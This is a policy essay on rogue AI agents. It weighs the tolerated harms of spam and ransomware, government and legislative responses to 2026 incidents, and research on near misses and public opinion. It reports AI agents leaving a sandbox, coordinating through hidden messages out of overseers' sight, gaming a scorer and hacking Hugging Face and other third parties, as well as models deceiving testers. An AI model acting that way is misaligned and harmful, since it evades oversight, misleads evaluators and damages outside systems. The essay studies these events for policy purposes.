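Accepting a harm can also be reasonable. Every large shop loses some stock to thieves. Searching every customer would probably stop most theft, but the shop would lose more in sales than it saved. Tolerating the theft makes sense because the shop knows roughly what it loses, the loss is fairly stable, and even a bad month won't bankrupt it. If thefts doubled every year, the same policy would soon be a mistake, but a manager who reset the "normal" level of theft each January to the previous year's figure might not notice.

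Spam now looks mostly like the shop's losses, although filters do not stop all the harm that arrives by email. In 2025 the FBI received 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to get a payment. That was nearly seven times as many as it received about ransomware. Ransomware is harder to classify. Ransoms have levelled off and more victims can recover without paying, which points to acceptance. But the number of claimed victims and the size of the worst losses suggest that officials may instead be getting used to a growing harm.

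### What would make rogue agents tolerable?

The most important factor would be whether the number of agents levels off. Spam was limited because a spammer who earned $8 per million messages could not afford much extra cost. A self-sustaining agent that rented its own server would face a similar limit, since it would have to earn the rent. Agents that ran on hijacked devices would pay nothing, so their numbers would depend on how many devices were vulnerable and how quickly people removed the agents from them.

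A stable population of rogue agents could still become more dangerous, because the agents might switch to a better model whenever a company published its weights. A spam message, by contrast, does about as much harm today as it did in 2008. Officials would therefore need to know what the agents could do as well as how many there were, since a thousand agents that had learned to break into banks could be worse than a million that slowed down televisions.

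Whether a threat is tolerated also depends on how much harm it could plausibly do in a single day. Even at its worst, spam only fills inboxes, because the messages do not add up to anything larger. Rogue agents that shared a model and passed notes to their successors might all attack the same target or exploit the same flaw at once. Insurers lose money if they misjudge this risk, so their policies would be informative. If they covered ordinary damage from rogue agents but excluded a large outbreak, much as Lloyd's excluded the most destructive state-backed attacks after NotPetya, that would suggest they saw a limit only to the everyday losses.

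Delay might also make removal more expensive. Suppose an outbreak does $10 million of damage a year and a full clean-up would cost $100 million. If the damage stays constant, it takes ten years to equal the cost of the clean-up, so waiting may be the better choice. If the damage doubles every year, the total passes $100 million during the fourth year, and by then there are more copies to find and the clean-up probably costs more. Waiting would make more sense if defenders could block agents cheaply at the point of attack, as filters block spam, than if they had to find and wipe every infected machine.

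Officials could avoid the shuttle managers' mistake by setting a limit in advance, such as a number of infected machines or a level of damage, beyond which they would pay for a clean-up. They would also need a count that did not rely on victims choosing to report. The United States still has no such count for ransomware, more than five years after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

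## What did governments do after AI agents attacked real systems in 2026?

The AI agent incidents of 2026 are the closest thing yet to a test of how governments would respond to a rogue AI outbreak. The test is imperfect because the agents came from known companies that could switch them off, officials knew whom to question, and the main attack had ended before the public heard about it. The damage was also small, so a mild response might have been proportionate and would not prove that governments would ignore something worse. Still, legislators had to decide for the first time what to do about agents that had broken into other organizations' computers without being told to.

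### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to exploit a security flaw to obtain a hidden "flag". OpenAI said it had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and had run the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no internet connection. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

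OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents left one another messages in Artifactory, an internal store from which they all installed software. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* traces this to training runs in May. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that by 26 May the models had also reached the internet, and that a team at OpenAI noticed. OpenAI took the store offline and rebuilt it in early July. On 8 July the agents started writing messages in the names of the store's directories instead. About 1,200 agents eventually used this method, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

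The attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part, began as an effort to pass their exercises. Many agents believed the exercises were impossible, so they looked for other ways to get the flag, or for ways to make the automated scorer accept a false one. Between 11 and 13 July, they used exposed login details and security flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines. They also took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

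Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. For five days, the public knew about an attack by AI agents but not its source, and this part of the episode most resembles a real outbreak. The public learned the source because OpenAI disclosed it, which nobody could do for agents whose developer had lost track of them or never had a record of them.

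On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the breach. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a 91-page analysis with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the enormous record. Its three investigators did not catch the model lying but were not confident that they would have, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

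OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and admitted that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, expected AI to improve so quickly that another warning shot might not come in time.

### What the other companies disclosed

Anthropic announced its three break-ins on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of records that its first search had missed. Anthropic reported that it then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's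 database.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models apparently believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that account. When its researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty set-up. A legislator who relied on the July explanation would have concluded that the problem lay in one contractor's test environment and that a technician could fix it.

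*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed similar cases. Google's exploit_agent disclosure in November concerned criminals' software, but in May Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had contributed to a METR study of AI companies' own agents. The study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by leaving a sandbox or hiding what they had done (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Officials who read it had a published record of near misses two months before the Hugging Face breach, much as the nuclear industry had the near miss at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island.

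More cases emerged in the autumn. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) lists attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and intrusion into an Australian government health website. OpenAI told "dozens of third parties" that its agents had affected them and paused some of its training.

### What was already under way

Several measures that people now associate with the July breach predate it. California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not in a test designed to provoke that behaviour, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report the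 breach. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline but does not take effect until January 2027.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed in 2025 that the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for risks such as loss of control. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner published a bill to create a federal registry of trusted AI agents (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill based on a draft from the same month, covers transparency, outside audits and incident reporting by AI developers.

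In May, American intelligence and cybersecurity agencies joined four allied countries in publishing guidance on using AI agents safely. In June, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to patch their most dangerous flaws first, because AI was shortening the time attackers needed to exploit them, according to ExecutiveGov. The order is binding on those agencies but does not apply outside the government.

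At the same time, the White House was trying to remove state rules. President Trump's order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's AI act, the state replaced it with a weaker one. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a statement that federal law already overrides parts of laws like Colorado's. Ten days later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, interrupting a deliberate campaign to reduce regulation.

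An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the FTC was also investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach cannot have prompted it.

### From the kill switch to the Senate hearing

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the first new bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day.

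The act would probably not have covered the breach its sponsors cited. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that an incident counts only if it occurs outside "structured testing", and that the act applies to systems a company offers to others. The July attack began inside a test, and an unreleased model carried out most of it. Even without those exclusions, a shutdown order would have come after the attack was over, and OpenAI told the public about the attack within ten days of its start anyway. The act would be even less useful against an outbreak of open-weight models, which no developer can switch off.

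On 3 September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, a year to write guidance on identifying, logging and controlling AI agents. Gottheimer said it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent", according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). The comparison overstates the bill, since a driver's licence is compulsory. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the standards would be voluntary for most organizations, though the bill would press companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

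In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were also negotiating a safety bill. But LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report by the news site Semafor in which people familiar with the talks said the main reason for them was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported on 15 September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their older testing bill. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus in Congress and that the president still opposed regulation.

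Trump chose a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which executives from six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed at the White House on 29 September. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and sets out "layers of controls and audits". Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Blumenthal replied that a company could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

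Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue agents the next day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, and OpenAI pointed out that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday. Hawley wanted AI companies to pay for the harm their agents do, as makers of other faulty products must. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of his fellow Republicans were more worried about falling behind China, while Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards.

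The witnesses proposed several measures to the senators. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks in without its developer's knowledge. He proposed strict liability for serious injuries and deaths, so that victims would not have to prove the developer was at fault. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave an early and demanding definition of a warning shot, asked Congress to make companies give third parties their incident logs. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

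### Liability and an investigations board

On 1 October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which addresses the problem of intent. A company or person who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

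This bill would have changed OpenAI's position the most. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, since it was testing that ability. Its lawyers could have argued that the sandbox was a reasonable precaution, but a prosecutor could have replied that the company had known since May that models were getting out of it. The prospect of facing that argument in court might have persuaded managers to stop the tests in early June. However, the bill depends on finding somebody to sue, which could be very hard after an outbreak.

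Two lawsuits seek a similar result under existing law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's law on unauthorized computer access. Florida's attorney general sued the company and Altman, and asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models unless a third party has approved its safeguards. If a judge granted that request, OpenAI would face a tighter limit than any bill in Congress would impose, at least until an appeal.

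In November House Republicans introduced four more bills, mostly about federal networks. One, the AI INSIGHT Act, would help civilian agencies see which AI agents are running on their systems and shut them off. Another, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to establish the causes of major incidents and recommend improvements. The board could not regulate or enforce rules, and its findings would not make anyone liable.

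The board would replace the disbanded Cyber Safety Review Board, and its basis in statute would make it harder to abolish. It might still struggle to run the models involved and study their training data, which METR considers part of a proper investigation. If it needed a company's consent for that access, the company could set limits, as OpenAI did when it restricted the outside investigators to one week in July.

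### What each measure would have changed

The best chance to prevent the breach came on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, when OpenAI's staff saw that models had reached the internet. These measures would have helped most if they had made OpenAI stop, fix the sandbox or tell someone outside the company.

| Measure | Date | Status in early December | Binding? | Likely effect on the July breach |
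|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI law | In force January 2026 | In force | Yes | Possibly a report to the state afterwards |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Takes effect January 2027 | Yes | None, since it was not yet in force |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | 2025 | No vote | Would be | Uncertain, since the main model was unreleased |
| Warner's agent registry | June | Not passed | Partly | Little, since it concerns agents on the market |
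| FRONTIER Act | Draft in June | Being rewritten | Would be | Possibly an audit or report after the May escape |
| CISA's patching order | June | In force | On federal agencies | None |
| FTC investigation | Confirmed 30 September | Under way when confirmed | Could lead to orders | None beforehand |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | In committee | Would be | Probably none |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 3 September | Not passed | On few organizations | Better logs, if OpenAI had followed the standards |
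| White House accord | 29 September | Signed | No | Audits might have caught the May escape |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | 1 October | Not passed | Would be | A strong reason to act in May, and lawsuits afterwards |
| Investigations board | November | Not passed | No | A wider inquiry afterwards |

Three of the twelve measures might have made OpenAI act on the May escape: the FRONTIER Act, the accord and the Accountability Act. Of these, only the accord is in effect, and OpenAI can ignore it without penalty. The only binding rules in force, in California and for federal agencies, predate the breach and did not stop it.

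The table is a little unfair to some of the bills, because their sponsors were trying to prevent future incidents as well as respond to the last one. Better records of which agents are running on a hospital's network could help contain an outbreak, even though they would not have helped Hugging Face. But the mismatch is greatest in the Kill Switch Act, which was the quickest response and the one most closely identified with the breach.

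### The midterm elections

The elections on 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Lieu won the fourth most senior post among House Democrats and said Congress could pass his bill before the new members arrived.

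It had not done so by early December. The session ends on 3 January, and sponsors must start again with any bill that has not passed by then. Hawley will also lose his subcommittee chairmanship, because Republicans will be in the minority.

In November, much of Congress's attention went to another AI scandal, over sales of Nvidia chips to China. Members of both parties tried to add tighter export controls to the annual defence bill, one of the few bills Congress reliably passes. Eighteen days after the main story broke, the Commerce Department also issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through foreign data centres, though officials may have been preparing it already. As with pipelines in 2021, an agency issued a binding rule using power it already had. No agency had such power over OpenAI's tests.

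The election changed the FRONTIER Act more than any other bill. The original version, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose more about AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

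House members also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen Republicans and Democrats. It plans to quickly assess the causes of future AI failures and advise Congress on them. The caucus has no legal powers, but it could help Congress write bills before the next incident.

### An open window or a set of gestures?

One argument that the policy window is still open is that Congress took ten months to pass its reporting law after the Colonial Pipeline attack, and less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face breach. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with subpoenas and closer questioning of how companies test their models. Companies also kept finding more incidents, which put the breach back in the news and gave legislators new reasons to act.

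Others can point out that the federal government produced a hearing, a pledge and many bills, all of which took little effort. Sabin noted in September that AI bills had gained little traction, and on 2 December Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described an absence of comprehensive federal legislation. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. "Gestures" is a fair description of the federal response in 2026 if the test is which measures remain in force after the coverage ends. The breach had not yet led to any binding federal rule on AI developers.

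What happens in 2027 depends heavily on Trump. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills require, and about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes this obstacle because it could force Democrats to settle for light regulation. Such a compromise seems the most likely route to a federal law. Incident reporting and outside audits have some support in both parties and resemble what the companies have already promised. Criminal liability for executives would be much harder to get past the president.

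States can pass their own AI laws without the president's signature. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to bring back a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. Congress could still overrule the states. Fiefia objects to a proposed three-year limit on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". If Congress responded to the breach with a law that used Obernolte's original wording, that law could prevent states from going further on the problems the breach exposed.

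## Do small incidents raise public alarm or dull it?

If AI agents keep breaking into other people's systems without causing a catastrophe, each incident might make people more alert to a larger danger, or the run of incidents might teach them that such incidents always end without much harm. The difference matters for policy because, in the model of repeated outbreaks above, even mild habituation kept legislators from ever acting. Psychologists have studied both reactions in experiments on other hazards, and pollsters asked Americans about AI throughout 2026, though so far the experiments are more informative than the polls.

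### How people read a lucky escape

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

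In another of their experiments, participants controlled a rover on Mars as a severe storm approached. The experimenters told everyone that driving through a storm carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Of the participants who heard nothing about earlier missions, 13% drove on, compared with 75% of those who heard that earlier rovers had come through storms undamaged.

Some of that shift may be sensible. If the risk was 40%, three rovers in a row would escape damage only about one time in five (0.6^3), so a run of escapes is a reason to suspect the true risk is lower. But a handful of missions seems too little evidence to justify so large a change.

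A near miss can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin asked people about hazards such as hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People became less cautious when they saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen, and so as a sign of resilience. When the story included a sign of how close the disaster had come, such as a tree crushing a neighbour's car, they saw the escape as evidence of vulnerability and took more precautions.

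These were mostly hypothetical choices, but airlines seem to behave similarly. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed American airlines' safety records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

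The Hugging Face breach could suggest that the system is resilient, because it did little lasting damage, or that it is vulnerable, because OpenAI had missed warning signs since May. Someone who heard only about the damage would probably be less alarmed than someone who also heard about the missed signs.

### Warnings that come to nothing

In a false alarm, unlike a near miss, the danger never arrives. The best evidence that false alarms increase deaths comes from tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Roughly three in four tornado warnings in that period were false alarms, but the share varied from place to place. Where it was one standard deviation higher, a tornado's expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and its expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. Simmons and Sutter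 could not observe whether individuals had ignored a warning, so something else about those places may explain part of the difference.

Evidence from hurricanes is more reassuring. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, which struck North Carolina within two months of each other in 1996. South Carolina's evacuation orders for Bertha had turned out to be unnecessary, but this had little influence on whether residents left when Fran approached. Hurricanes are rarer than tornado warnings, and residents can follow a storm for days and judge the risk for themselves.

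*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), reports a laboratory study in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. They received advice from a computer, and some of its warnings were false alarms. Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were very common, but lowering the rate slightly did not significantly improve them. They made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

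AI warnings currently look more like tornado warnings than hurricane warnings, because companies and researchers issue them often and most people cannot check them. Anthropic's October warning about cheap TV boxes, for example, was conditional on small models continuing to improve. But headlines seldom include such conditions, so if no outbreak follows, many readers will remember only that the company was wrong.

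### Accidents as signals

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that people judge an accident partly by what it implies about future ones. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider concern because people feel they understand trains. A minor accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can have enormous consequences if people see it as a sign of worse to come.

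Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on many qualities, such as whether the risk was voluntary and whether scientists understood it. Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the variation in ratings across 81 hazards and 18 qualities. People saw accidents as stronger signals when the hazard scored highly on both.

Slovic's main example was the Three Mile Island accident, which killed nobody but in his view had costlier effects on society than any other accident in American history. However, orders for new reactors had already collapsed before it. His ratings also show what people thought of different hazards, not how their views changed after a real accident.

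Slovic's account suggests that an early AI outbreak could cause great alarm even if it did little damage, because few people understand AI agents and many fear them. It also suggests that later outbreaks might cause less alarm, because people who use agents every day and have heard about a dozen outbreaks may come to think of outbreaks as they think of train crashes, even though the agents may be growing more capable.

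### Do AI warnings wear out?

Some writers on AI risk think that premature alarms are already dulling public concern. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and many people ridiculed him. *The Lemoine Effect*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses his case to describe a general pattern. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and others correctly dismiss it because the technology is still too weak. When the technology improves, the alarm is hard to raise again because society has learned not to take it seriously.

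According to If Anyone Builds It, the world has already ignored several warnings. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses and obtaining nuclear codes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceived the researchers testing them. A system from the Japanese company Sakana AI tried to change its own code to give itself more time for a task. The essay concedes that none of these systems was dangerous and that they may only have been playing the role of a rogue AI.

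The Lemoine effect is a theory about false alarms, so the hurricane study counts against it. The theory also generalizes from a few examples to all alarms about AI. People can still raise the fear that AI could escape human control. Critics dismissed it for years, yet in 2026 it led to a Senate hearing and several bills. The effect may be stronger for claims that nobody can test, such as Lemoine's, than for claims that a break-in can confirm.

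Gwern's *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* argues that a warning shot by definition does no serious harm, so the system behind it will probably look incompetent or even endearing, like a small child threatening an adult. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona that Bing's chatbot adopted in early 2023, which threatened to kill users or report them to the police. Because Sydney could do neither, people turned the threats into jokes and songs, while Microsoft patched the behaviour without fixing its underlying cause.

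Sceptics can then cite the growing list of harmless incidents as evidence that there is nothing to fear. Gwern compares this to arguments about the Cold War. When someone lists the times commanders nearly launched nuclear weapons, others may reply that each one is reassuring because no war followed. Gwern links this reasoning to the normalization of deviance, which Vaughan described at NASA.

The sceptics are partly right, because harmless outbreaks are evidence that later ones will be harmless too. Suppose officials think it equally likely that each outbreak has a 20% or a 1% chance of ending in disaster, which averages to about 10%. After five harmless outbreaks, they should lower their estimate for the next one to about 6%. But if outbreaks become more frequent and five happen the next year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 21%, double the original estimate for a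 single outbreak. The calculation also assumes that agents do not improve, and a good record with weak agents is little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

Gwern's evidence also has a weakness because it comes from past disasters. Investigators of a disaster nearly always find earlier warnings that people ignored, but when people heed a warning and prevent a disaster, there is no disaster report to record it. Repeated near misses need not make people complacent if someone has the job of studying them. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers, and the aviation industry uses them to find hazards before they cause a crash.

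### American opinion before and after the July breach

Few pollsters asked the same question before and after 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which makes it hard to tell whether the 2026 break-ins alarmed or reassured the public. Quinnipiac University did, asking Americans whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In March, 55% of 1,397 adults expected more harm (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). At the end of September the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac called little changed (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*).

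Opinion was also stable on a question closer to a rogue AI outbreak. In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, about the same as in the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll.

Older polls with different wording suggest that this fear is not new. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Of the 4,415 adults polled, 22% disagreed, according to Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023). In August 2025, 67% of Americans expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately could not control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). Three years of warnings and minor incidents do not seem to have reduced the fear, which counts against a strong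 version of the Lemoine effect.

One Reuters/Ipsos question did show a rise. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of 1,277 adults thought in September that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. That was the highest share since the question began in March. But the August poll was also taken after the breach. The rise, if it was real, came after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and company leaders called for a slowdown in September. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed the news of those calls.

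Americans were becoming more worried about AI well before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. In the longest series, from the Pew Research Center, 37% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in November 2021. The figure was 50% by 2025, according to Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025). In late June 2026, just before the breach, it was 52%, in a survey of 3,488 adults that Roser includes. A Fox News poll of 1,001 voters in December 2025 found 63% extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years.

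| Question | Earlier result | Later result | Spans the July breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Yes |
| Reuters/Ipsos: could AI get out of control and endanger humankind? | About the same (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) | Yes |
| Reuters/Ipsos: is AI having a negative effect on society? | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | No, both came after it |
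| Pew: are you more concerned than excited about AI? | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | No, both came before it |

### How worried are people?

Individual polls in the autumn of 2026 found widespread concern, although how much depended on the wording. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A CBS/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)).

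Poll results on extinction depend heavily on wording. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In mid-September, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents in another poll saw at least a moderate risk. But only 33% agreed that there was a "high risk" of human extinction in an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. People can be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely, so the three results may reflect much the same opinion.

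The October poll also found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the danger that the July breach demonstrated. Far fewer saw a high risk of extinction. Without an earlier answer to the same question, there is no way to tell whether the breach persuaded them. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. Many Americans may therefore have taken the summer's events as a lesson about hacking rather than about losing control of AI.

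Concern extends beyond the United States. In an online poll of 1,800 Russian adults from 3 to 6 November, 59% thought that fears of AI escaping human control were definitely or probably justified, and 31% thought them exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that older Russians were more worried than younger ones, whereas in the AP-NORC poll, Americans under 30 were more worried than those over 60. This difference would be odd if the news about rogue agents were the main cause of concern in both countries.

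### Errors and other causes

The polls are too small to detect modest changes. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll had a margin of error of three percentage points. The difference between two polls of that size has a margin of error of about four points, so the rise from 36% to 39% could easily be chance. Each poll would need roughly 4,800 respondents to detect a two-point change.

Average concern can also stay flat while individual opinions change. If the breach alarmed a tenth of the public and reassured another tenth, the total would stay the same, and researchers could detect the changes only by surveying the same people before and after. Yes-or-no questions about concern also miss people who were already concerned and became more so.

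Even a large rise in public alarm would have several possible causes. In June, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). CBS News found that people who expected AI to eliminate jobs were more pessimistic about AI in general. Some people object to noisy data centres near their homes.

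EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a November poll in which 26% of registered voters approved of how Trump was handling AI. His overall approval rating was 32%, so some who disapproved of his AI policy were probably expressing a broader dislike of him.

### Worry and votes

People can answer a pollster's question without weighing it against other concerns, but they have to weigh many issues at once when they vote. Data centres mattered to many voters in the November midterms but were not the most crucial issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In exit polls by CBS News (2026), voters ranked the economy and the state of democracy highest. A voter who opposes a local data centre may have no opinion about rogue agents.

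A Reuters/Ipsos poll from 6 to 9 November asked what Democrats should focus on when they take over Congress. Truthout's *Post-Midterm Poll Finds That Two-Thirds of Americans Disapprove of Trump* reports that 52% wanted a focus on regulating AI, compared with 67% for lowering health care costs and 62% for ending the war in Iran. Only 19% did not want a focus on AI. Lange's *Trump approval holds at 32%, near lowest of his career* reports a sample of 1,705 adults and a margin of error of about two points, so the gap between AI and the other two issues is unlikely to be due to chance.

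Legislators who regulate AI would therefore meet little public resistance, but they may also face little backlash if they wait. Most Americans already say they are worried about AI. A new outbreak could change policy without worrying many more of them, if it made the people who already worry care about AI as much as they do about their medical bills.

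## Who decides what an outbreak is blamed on?

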